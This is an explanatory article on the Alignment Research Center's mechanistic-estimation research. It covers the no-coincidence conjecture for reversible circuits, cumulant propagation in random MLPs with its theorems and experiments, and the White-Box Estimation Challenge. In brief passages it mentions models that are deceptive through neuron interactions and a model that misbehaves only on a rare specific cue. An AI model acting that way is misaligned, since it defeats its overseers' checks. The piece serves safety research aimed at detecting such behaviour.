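ARC has turned only the second premise into an exact mathematical conjecture, and only for a restricted case. The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate is a one-to-one function, so different inputs always give different outputs. Let C be a reversible circuit on 3n bits. C has property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in n zeros.

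The computational no-coincidence conjecture says that there is a fast algorithm V, the verifier, which takes a circuit C and some advice π and either accepts or rejects, such that:

- whenever C has property P, some reasonably short π makes V accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

"Fast" and "reasonably short" mean that the running time and the length grow no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size.

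When n = 10, the circuit has 30 bits, and about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambles these inputs thoroughly, each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 such cases. The chance of there being none, as property P requires, is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. For general n, it is about e^(−2ⁿ). Yet some circuits have property P, such as the one that flips every bit, which turns final zeros into ones. The conjecture is that every circuit with the property has some structure that explains it, and that a short string can describe this structure.

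ARC chose property P partly because sampling can't settle whether a circuit has it. With n = 100, finding one violation of P in a random reversible circuit would take about 2¹⁰⁰ tries. In an earlier attempt, the surprising property was that a circuit outputs 1 on every input, which a verifier could have tested well enough by running a few random inputs.

If the 99% were 100%, V would accept only circuits that have property P, and its advice would amount to a short proof. The conjecture would then be equivalent to NP = coNP, which DeDeo's argument assumes is false. Because V may accept the remaining 1%, the advice can give a reason to expect P without proving it. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and thoroughly scrambles the other 2n. We would then expect one violation on average, and the chance of none is 1/e, or about 37%. V has to accept every such circuit that has P.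 If nothing else about their structure distinguishes these circuits from the 63% that lack P, V will accept those too. So V's acceptance means only that a circuit's structure makes P plausible.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a proof or refutation of the conjecture. ARC expects that the conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because no proof could rule out a circuit that has property P by luck. A refutation is easier to imagine. Neyman noted that it would only have to show that every verifier misses at least one inexplicable circuit, without exhibiting a particular one. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, with one extra assumption, a slightly weakened form of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger forms. Under that assumption, refuting any of the stronger forms would also refute the weakened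 one.

There is little direct evidence on the conjecture. Neyman reported that ARC had generated some small circuits with property P, and that the structure responsible was obvious. But a small circuit has little room for structure that is hard to find. ARC has said that if the conjecture were refuted, it might lose faith that neural networks have the kind of explanations it wants, and change direction.

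### Extending the conjecture to neural networks

The conjecture for circuits relies on the fact that random reversible circuits behave like random functions, which makes it clear what would count as a coincidence. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, asked when a wide network with random weights also behaves like a random function. Using a standard approximation for wide networks, they found that with suitably scaled weights, the network's outputs on different inputs become nearly independent exactly when the activation function, which each neuron applies to its input, is nonlinear and averages to zero over a standard normal distribution.

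The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, so its average output is positive, about 0.40. Every neuron's output therefore has a positive part that is the same for any two inputs. Two unrelated inputs have a correlation of about 0.32 after one layer of ReLUs, and each further layer pushes it closer to 1, so a deep random ReLU network gives nearly the same output on every input. The tanh function treats positive and negative numbers symmetrically and averages to zero, so correlations shrink towards zero from layer to layer. Subtracting 0.40 from ReLU has the same effect.

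Dunbar and Aaronson then stated a no-coincidence conjecture for random tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs. In their version, the surprising property is that none of the 2ⁿ inputs made up of +1s and −1s produces an output with all negative entries. They took no position on whether the conjecture is true.

As stated, though, the property isn't rare. On any one input, each output entry is negative with probability one half, independently of the others, so all n are negative with probability 2⁻ⁿ. With 2ⁿ inputs, the expected number of all-negative outputs is one. If different inputs behave independently, about 37% of random networks have none. The verifier would have to accept all of these networks, but the conjecture allows it to accept only 1% of random networks. Requiring only a fixed half of the entries to be negative would probably fix this, since we would then expect 2^(n/2) such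 outputs, and finding none would be surprising.

The independence result for neural networks is also weaker than the one for reversible circuits. Random reversible circuits of moderate size come exponentially close to having independent outputs. For neural networks, Dunbar and Aaronson could show only that the dependence shrinks polynomially with width, and making it exponentially small might take an exponentially wide network. A property that involves 2ⁿ inputs at once could be sensitive to the remaining dependence.

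### What counts as mechanistic

The matching sampling principle would be trivially true if it did not require the estimator to be mechanistic, because sampling itself would meet the other two conditions, on average over its random draws. Yet ARC has no definition of "mechanistic."

The working rule against extrapolation applies to the parts of a network as well as the whole. If two neurons are correlated on 100 sampled inputs, the estimator must not assume that they are correlated in general. The Alignment Research Center also describes the aim as breaking a frightening object into pieces that can't conspire. A single neuron is too simple to be deceptive, but studying neurons one at a time would miss deception that arises from their interactions. So the pieces have to be simple and unrelated to one another.

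ARC has no definition of "mechanistic", but it says its researchers have firm enough opinions about what counts to guide their work. That may be good enough for judging one algorithm at a time, and ARC has proofs for some families of random networks. If an estimator is thousands of times more accurate than sampling, it hardly matters whether we call it mechanistic. But a general refutation would have to show that no mechanistic estimator works, which is impossible without knowing which estimators count as mechanistic.

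### Advice that the estimator cannot check

The principle doesn't require the estimator to check that its advice is true. ARC defends this with an example. Suppose a training algorithm tries random parameters until it finds a network whose average output is, purely by chance, far from what we would predict from its structure. The explaining algorithm has followed the search, so it can record that the network is unusual in this way. But it has no short way to demonstrate this, and the estimator has to accept the record without checking it.

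If the advice had to be checkable, ARC would allow the estimator more time, O(|θ| · Time(M_θ)/ε²). The extra factor of |θ| compensates for the selection of θ. A string of |θ| bits can specify any of 2^|θ| networks, and the most extreme of that many random draws lies roughly √|θ| standard deviations from the average. Its squared error is about |θ| times larger, so reducing it to the usual level takes about |θ| times as many runs. For a network with a billion parameters, competing with 10,000 samples would then take on the order of ten trillion runs, which ARC doesn't expect anyone to be able to carry out.

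It argues that the train-and-explain version makes checking unnecessary because its accuracy guarantee already covers the advice that Expl produces. This is a good answer if someone has proved the guarantee for the training method in use. Otherwise, a bug in the explaining algorithm or structure that it overlooked would make the estimate wrong without warning.

### Structure that the weights hide

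Most cryptographers believe that any program can be obfuscated, which roughly means rewritten so that nobody with realistic computing power can learn more from the code than from running it. If a network's weights hid its workings this well, an estimator that had only the weights could do little better than run the network.

The version of the principle that requires only that advice exist still holds, because the advice could contain the original program. But such advice is hard to find from the finished weights. ARC accepts that this is hopeless in the worst case, so it wants to follow training as it happens and add whatever the model learns to the advice. Suppose a model learns that a certain chemical would improve refrigerators but destroy the ozone layer. An estimator with that fact in its advice could account for the danger even if no human knew about it. ARC thinks one can probably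 extract everything of this kind from the training run. But this wouldn't help an outside auditor who receives only the weights, or anyone studying a model whose developer kept no record of its training.

*Steelmanning heuristic arguments*, an essay by a researcher who spent about three months at ARC and left as a critic, considers a circuit that might always output 0 because it searches for counterexamples to the Riemann hypothesis and there are none. Fully explaining that circuit would require knowing that the hypothesis is true. Some true statements of this type have no proof, so the essay concludes that any sufficiently general claim that everything happens for a reason will fail, because of either logic or cryptography. The researcher still came to think that ARC had identified an interesting class of problems. People do useful mathematics even though some truths are unprovable, and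 the claim could be limited to short proofs, or to cases where one person built the reason in and another has to recover it.

Trained networks may be among the manageable cases, since gradient descent isn't designed to encrypt anything. So far ARC has no worked example to support this. In 2026 it acknowledged that it didn't fully understand any non-trivial problem that requires finding structure and turning it into advice, and said that continued failure to find such an example would be "a huge red flag".

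## Proofs for random networks

ARC has proved that, for some wide networks with random weights, an estimate deduced from the weights can beat sampling. Such networks are easier to handle than trained ones because nothing has selected their weights, so there is no hidden structure to describe and the estimator needs no advice.

The proofs concern multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a simple kind of network in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. An MLP with L hidden layers and width n turns a list x of n numbers into another list of n numbers:

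M(x) = W⁽ᴸ⁺¹⁾ φ(W⁽ᴸ⁾ … φ(W⁽¹⁾ x) …)

Each W is an n × n matrix of weights, and the activation function φ acts on each number separately. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, ARC draws every weight independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2/n. The inputs are independent standard normal numbers. The task is to estimate the network's average output over all inputs, given one particular set of weights.

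Most of the theory of wide networks instead fixes the input and averages over random weights. That average wouldn't help here, because the last layer's weights are as likely to be negative as positive, so the average output over many networks is 0. But in a single network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, the average output over inputs is typically about 0.8 away from 0, and the estimator has to compute how far and in which direction. ARC averages over weights only when it scores the estimates.

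### Carrying cumulants from layer to layer

Cumulant propagation follows a list of statistics through the network without running a single input. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. For variables with mean 0, the third-order cumulant of X, Y and Z is E[XYZ], and the fourth-order cumulant of W, X, Y and Z is

E[WXYZ] − E[WX]E[YZ] − E[WY]E[XZ] − E[WZ]E[XY]

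which is whatever the covariances don't already account for. In a Gaussian distribution every cumulant of third or higher order is zero. A list that stops at second order therefore treats the activations as Gaussian, and a longer list corrects for the ways in which they are not.

At the input we know the whole list: the means are 0, the variances are 1 and everything else is 0. A linear layer then transforms it exactly. If Z = WX, then

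E[Zᵢ] = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ E[Xⱼ]

Cov(Zᵢ, Zₖ) = Σⱼ Σₗ Wᵢⱼ Wₖₗ Cov(Xⱼ, Xₗ)

and a cumulant of order r follows the same pattern with r weights in each term. This is exact but expensive. There are nʳ cumulants of order r, and updating them takes about nʳ⁺¹ operations.

The approximation comes in at the activation function. ARC writes φ as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which begin 1, z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z. These are uncorrelated with one another when z is standard normal, so the first few terms give the best approximation of their degree in mean squared error. For ReLU with a standard normal input,

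ReLU(z) = 0.399 + 0.5z + 0.199(z² − 1) − 0.017(z⁴ − 6z² + 3) + …

The Hermite coefficient hₖ is k! times the number in front of the k-th polynomial. It equals the average k-th derivative of φ, so h₀ is the mean output, and h₁ is 0.5 because ReLU has slope 1 on half of its inputs and 0 on the other half. A neuron whose input has a different mean or variance has its own coefficients.

If two neurons have jointly Gaussian inputs with covariance C, the covariance of their outputs is

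h₁h₁′C + (1/2)h₂h₂′C² + (1/6)h₃h₃′C³ + …

where the primes mark the second neuron's coefficients. When C is small, the later terms hardly matter.

Activation functions also create new cumulants. If three neurons have jointly Gaussian inputs, the third-order cumulant of those inputs is zero, but the third-order cumulant of their outputs is not, because the second neuron can link the first to the third through a term h₁h₂h₁·Cov(Z₁, Z₂)·Cov(Z₂, Z₃). For ReLUs with standard normal inputs and every correlation at 0.2, the three terms of this kind add up to 3 × 0.5 × 0.399 × 0.5 × 0.04, or about 0.012.

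ARC's general formula has a term for every way of linking the neurons through cumulants of any order. For ReLU, this sum is infinite, so the algorithm uses a maximum order K and keeps only the terms large enough to matter at that order. It returns the means at the last layer.

### An example by hand

Take a ReLU network with two neurons in each layer. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are independent and standard normal, and the first layer computes

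Z₁ = x₁

Z₂ = 0.2x₁ + 0.98x₂

Z₁ and Z₂ are exactly Gaussian, with mean 0, variance 1 (to three decimal places) and covariance 0.2. After the ReLUs:

- Each output has mean 1/√(2π) = 0.399.
- Each output has an average square of 0.5, half that of its input, so its variance is 0.5 − 0.399² = 0.341.
- The two outputs have covariance 0.2/4 + 0.04/(4π) = 0.050 + 0.003 = 0.053.

The exact covariance is also 0.053, so two terms of the series are enough. ARC's algorithm for K = 2 keeps only the first term and would use 0.050.

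Now suppose a neuron in the second layer has weights 1 and −1. Its input is D = ReLU(Z₁) − ReLU(Z₂), which has mean 0 and variance 0.341 + 0.341 − 2(0.053) = 0.575, for a standard deviation of 0.758. If we treat D as Gaussian, the neuron's own ReLU has an average output of 0.758 × 0.399 = 0.303. (Using 0.050 for the covariance would make it 0.304.)

The true average is 0.252, so the estimate is 20% too high. The error arises because D isn't close to Gaussian. It is exactly 0 whenever Z₁ and Z₂ are both negative, which happens 28% of the time. Its third-order cumulant is 0 by symmetry, but its fourth-order cumulant is 0.497. An estimator that tracked the fourth-order cumulant would add h₄ × 0.497/24 to the mean. Here h₄ = −0.399/0.758³ = −0.914, so the correction is −0.019 and the new estimate is 0.284, which removes a bit more than a third of the error.

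A wider layer needs a much smaller correction. Suppose the neuron receives 128 independent copies of this pair of ReLUs, with each weight divided by √128 to keep the variance at 0.575. The fourth-order cumulant falls to 0.497/128 = 0.004, and the correction shrinks to −0.00015. This happens because, by the central limit theorem, a sum of many weakly related terms is nearly Gaussian, whatever the distributions of the individual terms.

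### Two corrections for repeated neurons

In a random network the cumulants shrink with width at different rates. The covariance between the inputs to two neurons, for instance, is mostly a sum of n terms, each of size about 1/n and random in sign, so it typically comes to about 1/√n. ARC proved bounds of this kind for every order. Leaving out constants, they are:

| Cumulant of the inputs to a layer | Size | At width 10,000 |
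|---|---|---|
| Two different neurons | 1/√n | 0.01 |
| Three different neurons | 1/n | 0.0001 |
| Four different neurons | 1/n^1.5 | 0.000001 |
| Two neurons, each counted twice | 1/n | 0.0001 |

Cumulants in which a neuron appears more than once can be much larger than others of the same order, so dropping all cumulants above order K causes errors.

Truncating the covariance series can give a poor estimate of a neuron's variance, which is its covariance with itself. For a ReLU with a standard normal input, the series is 0.25 + 0.080 + 0 + 0.007 + …, so stopping after the first term gives 0.25 instead of 0.341. Widening the network doesn't reduce this error, because the variance of the input stays at 1. ARC therefore also expands powers of the activation function φ. The average of ReLU² is exactly 0.5, and subtracting the squared mean gives 0.341. ARC calls the cumulants of such powers power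 cumulants and uses them at every order. For example, a third-order cumulant that counts one neuron twice and another once comes from the covariance between φ² of the first neuron and φ of the second.

The other problem arises when K is odd. With K = 1 the algorithm tracks only means, but a ReLU's mean output also depends on the variance of its input, as the factor of 0.758 in the example shows. So the algorithm also carries the trace of the covariance matrix, which is the sum of the variances in the layer. With K = 3 it carries a similar total for the fourth-order cumulants in which neurons appear in pairs. A single number is enough because random weights mix the activations so evenly that one common factor nearly determines all these cumulants. Without the two corrections, the mean squared error stops falling as the network gets wider, and ARC also confirmed this by experiment.

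### Earlier work on covariance propagation

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* traces the idea of carrying means and variances through a network back at least to Frey and Hinton, who gave formulas for ReLU and several other activation functions in 1999. In 2018, Gast and Roth derived formulas for carrying them from layer to layer, but left out the covariances between neurons. In 2024, Wright, Nakahira and Moura derived the covariance series used above.

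The closest precursor is a 2022 paper by Fischer and colleagues. They explained how to carry cumulants through an MLP with Hermite expansions, and they trained small models this way on tasks such as recognizing handwritten digits, but their implementation and error analysis went no further than covariances. In 2026 Kuang and Lin calculated the covariances exactly instead of truncating the series. By ARC's analysis, this would make little difference for wide random networks, because the terms it recovers shrink with width faster than the remaining errors. ARC extended the method to any order and proved how fast the error falls.

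### The two theorems

Theorem 5.1 fixes the number of hidden layers L and assumes that the activation functions are polynomials. For weights θ drawn as described, it says that there is an estimator G such that, for every output i, as the width n goes to infinity,

E_θ[(G(θ, ε)ᵢ − E_x[M_θ(x)]ᵢ)²] = O(ε²)

and G runs in time O(n²/ε²). The tolerance ε can be at most 1 and may shrink as n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

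Theorem 5.2 adds the condition that ε² = O(1/n²), which means asking for fairly high accuracy. The running time then drops to O(n/ε²).

Sampling needs about 1/ε² inputs, and each takes about n² operations, for a total of about n²/ε². So ARC's basic algorithm, used to prove the first theorem, is as fast as sampling up to a constant factor. The factorized algorithm, used to prove the second, stores the largest set of cumulants in compressed form and is faster than sampling by a factor of n.

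In both cases the algorithm uses the smallest K for which 1/nᴷ is at most ε². The costs grow with n as follows:

| K | Mean squared error | Basic | Factorized | Sampling, for the same error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/n | n² | n² | n³ |
| 2 | 1/n² | n³ | n³ | n⁴ |
| 3 | 1/n³ | n⁴ | n³ | n⁵ |
| 4 | 1/n⁴ | n⁵ | n⁴ | n⁶ |

The advantage here is larger than the theorems guarantee because K has to be a whole number. An error slightly below 1/n² requires K = 3, where the basic algorithm takes n⁴ operations. Sampling would take only slightly more, so the theorem can't guarantee a gain.

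Both guarantees are about averages over random weights. At most 1% of networks can have a squared error more than 100 times the average, but the theorems don't identify which ones. They also don't specify how wide a network must be before the advantage appears.

Like the matching sampling principle, the theorems bound only absolute error, so they guarantee little about rare events. At width 1,000, reducing the typical error to a catastrophe rate of 10⁻¹⁸ requires K = 12, and even the factorized algorithm would then need on the order of 10³⁶ operations. The algorithm might do much better on rare events than the theorems guarantee, but experiments would have to test this.

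### Why the theorems assume polynomials

ReLU is not a polynomial, so neither theorem covers it. ARC believes that both results extend to ReLU and most other activation functions, and its experiments with ReLU networks show the predicted rates. The missing step in the proof is to bound the error from the Hermite terms that the algorithm drops. This is easy for a polynomial, whose Hermite series is finite, but ReLU's series is infinite, and ARC doesn't expect it to converge at any fixed width. ARC needs to show only the weaker result that, for a fixed number of terms, the error shrinks with width as fast as the first terms left out.

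ARC has a conditional version of the theorem that holds for any activation function meeting a short list of requirements. One is that small errors in a neuron's estimated mean and variance must cause only small errors in its Hermite coefficients. This is hard to guarantee for ReLU when a neuron's input barely varies. For an input with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the fourth coefficient is −0.399/σ³, which is about −0.4 at σ = 1 and −400 at σ = 0.1. Wide random networks should almost never contain such neurons, but a proof has to show that they are too rare to have much effect on the average.

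### Memory at the width of a large model

For K = 3, a network of width n has n³ third-order cumulants in each layer. At width 12,288, the width of OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3, that is about 1.9 × 10¹² numbers, or more than 7 terabytes at four bytes each. Since the order of the three neurons doesn't matter, storing each cumulant once cuts the count to about 3.1 × 10¹¹.

The factorized algorithm never writes the cumulants out. It keeps three tables A, B and C, each with n rows, and can recover the cumulant for neurons i, j and k as

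Σₘ Aᵢₘ Bⱼₘ Cₖₘ

averaged over the orderings of i, j and k. A table with n columns has n² entries, or 1.5 × 10⁸ at this width, which is about 12,000 times fewer than n³. Passing the cumulants through a linear layer now means multiplying each table by W, which takes on the order of n³ operations instead of n⁴.

But every activation layer adds 6n columns to each table, so after ℓ layers the three tables together hold 18ℓn² entries. That is 2.7 × 10⁹ entries after one layer and 2.6 × 10¹¹ after 96, the depth of GPT-3. At that depth, factorizing saves little memory compared with storing each cumulant once. These figures only illustrate scale, because GPT-3 is a transformer, which has attention layers that an MLP lacks, and no theorem covers transformers, even with random weights.

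### How depth eats the advantage

The theorems treat the depth L as a constant, which hides how quickly the error may grow with it. ARC conjectures that the mean squared error, as a fraction of the variance of the output, is at most

c_K (L/n)ᴷ

where c_K depends only on K. In the same units, sampling N inputs has an error of exactly 1/N at any depth.

If L is much smaller than n, raising K reduces the error bound quickly. Ignoring c_K, the bound for a network of width 256 with 4 hidden layers (L/n = 1/64) is about 1/4,000 for K = 2 and about 1/17 million for K = 4. With 64 hidden layers, L/n is 1/4 and the bounds are 1/16 and 1/256. With 256 hidden layers, (L/n)ᴷ is 1 for every K, so the bound is just c_K. If c_K is about 1, this is no better than the error from running the network on a single random input.

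Running time also grows with depth. The basic algorithm takes time proportional to L·nᴷ⁺¹. When K is at least 3, the factorized algorithm takes time proportional to L²·nᴷ, because later layers have larger tables to process. Judging by ARC's operation counts for ReLU networks, the factorized algorithm at width 256 with K = 3 stops needing fewer operations than the basic one at around 27 hidden layers.

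These formulas give a rough idea of how wide a network must be for the method to win. With K = 2, ARC's algorithm takes about 7n³L operations, as many as running the network on 3.5n inputs. By the conjectured bound, sampling would need n²/(c₂L²) inputs to be equally accurate. The method therefore wins when

n > 3.5 c₂L²

so the width has to grow with the square of the depth. If c₂ were 1, a network with 4 hidden layers would have to be wider than 56 and one with 8 wider than 224. A random MLP with 96 hidden layers would have to be wider than 32,000, and at width 12,288 sampling would still be ahead. The true value of c₂ could move these thresholds a long way in either direction, and the growth with depth is itself only a conjecture, though ARC's measurements roughly follow it.

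### Random products

Cumulant propagation follows a recipe that ARC calls deduction–projection: carry out one step of a calculation exactly, simplify the result so that it doesn't grow out of control, and repeat. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* applies the same recipe to averages of the form

E_x[F(c₁, x) · F(c₂, x) · … · F(cₖ, x)]

where F is a simple function and c₁ to cₖ are random.

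In the half-space problem, the cs are k random directions in n-dimensional space, and the goal is to estimate the share of all directions x that lie within 90 degrees of every c. This share is also how often all k neurons in a one-layer ReLU network are active at once. Presuming independence gives an estimate of 1/2ᵏ. For two directions with a correlation of 0.2, that estimate is 25%, but the true share is 28%.

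ARC's algorithm starts with the constant function 1. For each half-space in turn, it multiplies the current function by the function that is 1 on that half-space and 0 elsewhere, then replaces the product with the closest polynomial of low degree. At the end, it calculates the final polynomial's average exactly. To compete with 1/ε² samples in n dimensions, the polynomial's degree d has to be the largest whole number with nᵈ ≤ 1/ε². In 100 dimensions, competing with 10,000 samples requires degree 2, and a polynomial of that degree has 5,151 coefficients.

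Finding the closest polynomial by ordinary regression would be too slow, because it would take about 1/ε⁴ operations per direction, or 100 million in this case. The Alignment Research Center used Hermite polynomials to reduce the total to about k(log 1/ε)²/ε² operations, compared with kn/ε² for sampling.

More generally, the estimator has to choose what to drop at each simplification. It can use the distribution that the cs come from to work out which components of the running product the remaining factors are likely to interact with. It keeps those components and drops the others. The largest interaction among the dropped components limits the error.

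The same approach works for counting the solutions to random 3-SAT problems. Each problem lists k conditions on n true-or-false variables, such as "x₁ is true, or x₄ is false, or x₇ is true". Each condition rules out one eighth of the possible assignments, so if we presume the conditions are independent, we estimate 2ⁿ(7/8)ᵏ solutions. With 20 variables and 40 conditions, that is about 5,000 of roughly a million assignments. The true count also depends on which conditions share variables, so the algorithm must account for this.

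Permanents have been harder. To put a permanent in this form, we can let x be a random pairing of the matrix's rows with its columns and multiply the entries it picks out. If each entry is randomly +1 or −1, the problem is trivial because any two of these products are uncorrelated, so an estimator can add up as many as it has time for and count the rest as zero. If the entries are 0 or 1, the products are correlated, and ARC's method still performs noticeably worse than sampling. For half-spaces and 3-SAT, it roughly matches or beats sampling, up to logarithmic factors.

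All of these problems are highly symmetric, and the methods rely on that symmetry. In the half-space problem, every direction is equally likely. ARC believes it can also handle directions that cluster in a simple way around a single axis, but it has no general solution for directions drawn from an arbitrary Gaussian.

### Networks that the proofs leave out

Hilton lists random networks whose depth grows in proportion to their width as an open problem. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) believes there is a sample-free algorithm whose error doesn't grow with depth the way sampling error does, but it hasn't found one. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invites outsiders to improve on ARC's algorithms for random MLPs, with at least $100,000 in prizes.

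The question is also open for narrow networks when the estimate has to be very precise. At a fixed width, a sampler can always reduce its error by running more inputs. Raising K in cumulant propagation is not guaranteed to reduce the error, because the Hermite series may not converge. In a narrow network, a higher K can make the estimate worse.

Shared weights cause a different difficulty. A recurrent network applies the same matrix W at every step, but ARC's proof works one layer at a time and relies on each layer's weights being random and independent of all earlier layers. In a recurrent network, the activations at the second step already depend on W, and any direction that W amplifies gets amplified again at every later step. Recurrent networks can also carry out any computation, given enough size and time, so some random ones will contain interesting structure by luck. An estimator that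 had to be accurate for all of them as its running time increased would probably have to search for that structure without advice. ARC thinks solving the problem for random recurrent networks could be major progress towards the general matching sampling principle.

Training breaks the assumption behind both theorems, because gradient descent selects weights for their combined effect. In a random network of width 10,000, the third-order cumulant of three neurons' inputs is around 0.0001. If a trained network's task depends on a three-way relation, that cumulant need not be small. The same is true of cumulants whose order is far too high for the algorithm to track with a practical amount of compute.

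## Experiments on random networks

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, ARC tested cumulant propagation on random ReLU networks by comparing its estimates with the networks' true average outputs. The tests covered widths from 4 to 256, 2 to 12 hidden layers, and maximum cumulant orders K from 1 to 4. For each setting, ARC averaged the squared error over every output neuron and five random seeds.

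Nobody can calculate the true averages exactly, so ARC estimated them from 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) random inputs, far more than the compute budget of any tested method allowed. ARC divided each squared error by the variance of the output on a single random input, so a normalized error of one millionth matches the expected error from averaging a million samples. It measured compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are individual additions and multiplications.

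At width 256 with 2 hidden layers, the factorized algorithm's mean squared error was around 1,000 times lower than that of sampling with the same compute, so sampling would need around 1,000 times as many inputs to match it. With 4 hidden layers, the advantage was between 10 and 100 times, and ARC's best algorithms outperformed sampling across compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. With 8 hidden layers, the algorithm did worse than sampling once K reached 4. According to ARC's theory, it would outperform sampling again in a wider network, but these tests stopped at width 256.

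Quasi-Monte Carlo methods can be a stronger baseline than plain sampling. They spread the inputs evenly instead of drawing them independently, which reduced the error by a factor of between 1 and 10 in ARC's tests. Cumulant propagation reduced it considerably more on the shallower networks.

In wide enough networks, the error also shrank with width at the predicted rate of 1/nᴷ. Without the two corrections for repeated neurons, the method did worse than sampling in wide networks. Replacing ReLU with tanh or GELU, a smoother variant of ReLU, gave similar results.

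Counting FLOPs somewhat overstates the method's advantage. Nearly all of its operations are matrix multiplications, which computers do very efficiently, but the small remainder takes up most of the running time. ARC expects that more work on the code would fix this. For now, a thousandfold reduction in operations gives a smaller reduction in running time.

### Rare events in random networks

ARC's safety plan needs estimates of very small probabilities, so ARC tested these estimates separately. It replaced the last ReLU with a threshold that outputs 1 when its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that the input exceeds 3. The networks had width 256 and four hidden layers, including the threshold layer. ARC grouped the results from 205 random seeds into seven probability ranges, each a factor of ten wide.

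The factorized algorithm with K = 3 used about as many FLOPs as running the network on N = 5,695 inputs. An event of probability 1/N (about 0.00018) occurs once on average in N samples, so the typical sampling error is as large as the probability, no better than always guessing zero. For an event 100 times rarer, the typical sampling error is ten times the probability, while cumulant propagation had a relative error below 30%. Sampling would need about 6.3 million inputs, 1,100 times as many, to match that accuracy. Cumulant propagation outperformed sampling and three other baselines down to probabilities of about 2 × 10⁻⁸, nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/N.

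Probabilities further out in the tail are harder to estimate accurately because small errors have larger relative effects on them. Suppose a neuron's input is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.652, so that it exceeds 3 with probability 2.1 × 10⁻⁶. If the estimated standard deviation is 1% too high, the estimated probability is 24% too high. For a threshold that the input exceeds with probability 10⁻¹⁸, the same 1% error more than doubles the estimate.

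These rare events are also relatively easy to estimate, because the input to a neuron in a wide random network is close to Gaussian and a few cumulants describe its extremes quite well. A model that misbehaves on one specific cue is a harder case. If the cue is very rare, it has almost no effect on the low-order cumulants, so an estimator that tracks only those could miss the misbehavior.

### Training a network on the estimate

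Gradient descent can lower a cumulant estimate because the estimate is a differentiable function of the weights. ARC tried this with distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher. The teacher was a random network of width 16, the student had width 8, and both had 4 hidden layers. At each step, ARC estimated the student's average loss from the weights and adjusted the student to reduce it, without running either network on sampled inputs.

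The student learned well, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary stochastic gradient descent using a similar number of FLOPs per step. ARC suggests that this may be because its guarantees cover random networks, and a student stops being random as it learns. Width 8 is also far below the widths where cumulant propagation works best. Still, this was the paper's only experiment that trained a network away from its random starting point, and cumulant propagation had no advantage over sampling there.

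### A contest open to any method

In May 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened the problem to outsiders by launching the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge with AIcrowd, a platform that hosts machine learning contests. Contestants write a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average output of every neuron in its last layer. ARC allowed any method, including sampling, but strongly expected that the best possible algorithms would not use sampling. The contest tested this expectation by offering prize money that contestants could also win with sampling.

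The organizers made the networks four times deeper in Phase 1 than in the warm-up round (AIcrowd, *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, 2026), then made them wider and shallower in Phase 2 (AIcrowd, *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, 2026).

| Round | Width | Layers | FLOP budget per network | Equivalent runs of the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | about 65,000 |
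| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 2.72 × 10¹¹ | about 65,000 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 2⁴¹, or 2.2 × 10¹² | 65,536 |

The last column follows from the number of operations in one run. A network with L layers of width n multiplies a list of n numbers by an n × n matrix L times, which takes about 2Ln² operations. For Phase 2, one run takes 2 × 16 × 1,024² = 2²⁵ operations, and 2⁴¹/2²⁵ = 2¹⁶ = 65,536. For Phase 1, one run takes 2 × 32 × 256² = 2²² operations, and 2.72 × 10¹¹ divided by 2²² is about 64,850, close to 2¹⁶.

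A program's score is its mean squared error on the last layer multiplied by the share of the budget it used, and lower is better. Any share below 10% counts as 10% (the rules AIcrowd first published set this floor at 50%). A plain sampler gets the same score whether it uses the whole budget or a fifth of it, because a fifth of the inputs gives five times the squared error.

### Phase 1 went to the samplers

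The best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling, as AIcrowd acknowledged when it launched Phase 2. The detailed figures are for the public test networks and come from contestants, most of whom go by usernames.

One of the strongest published approaches, *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026), replaces random inputs with a fixed set. The contest networks have no bias terms, so doubling the input doubles the output. An exact formula can therefore average over the input's length, leaving only an average over directions. For this, the method uses a set of directions spread so evenly that it gives the exact average for any polynomial up to degree five. The entry scored 1.55 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 6.47 × 10⁻⁷ for plain sampling.

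This method still runs the network many times and averages the results. Hilton and colleagues note that quasi-Monte Carlo methods often beat random sampling without being mechanistic, so the success of fixed directions doesn't support ARC's conjecture. The approach is also close to its limit. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a contestant's survey of the published methods, reports that the participant kaileh57 proved a bound for infinitely wide networks of this depth. Under this bound, no other fixed set of up to 66,048 directions with non-negative weights can reduce a standard measure of error by more than about 0.02% compared with the set already in use. Greater accuracy would have to come from allowing negative weights on the directions or from adapting the method to the particular network by using the network's own weights.

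Some contestants combined sampling with propagation. In *Competing with Sampling by Moment Propagation* (2026), the participant hyojun_kwon ran random inputs through the network and used propagation to estimate the average activations at layer 6, where propagation is still accurate. If the sampled activations at layer 6 differed from this estimate, the sampled outputs were probably off in a related way, and the program corrected for this. On networks not used for tuning, the correction cut the variance by a factor of about 2.4.

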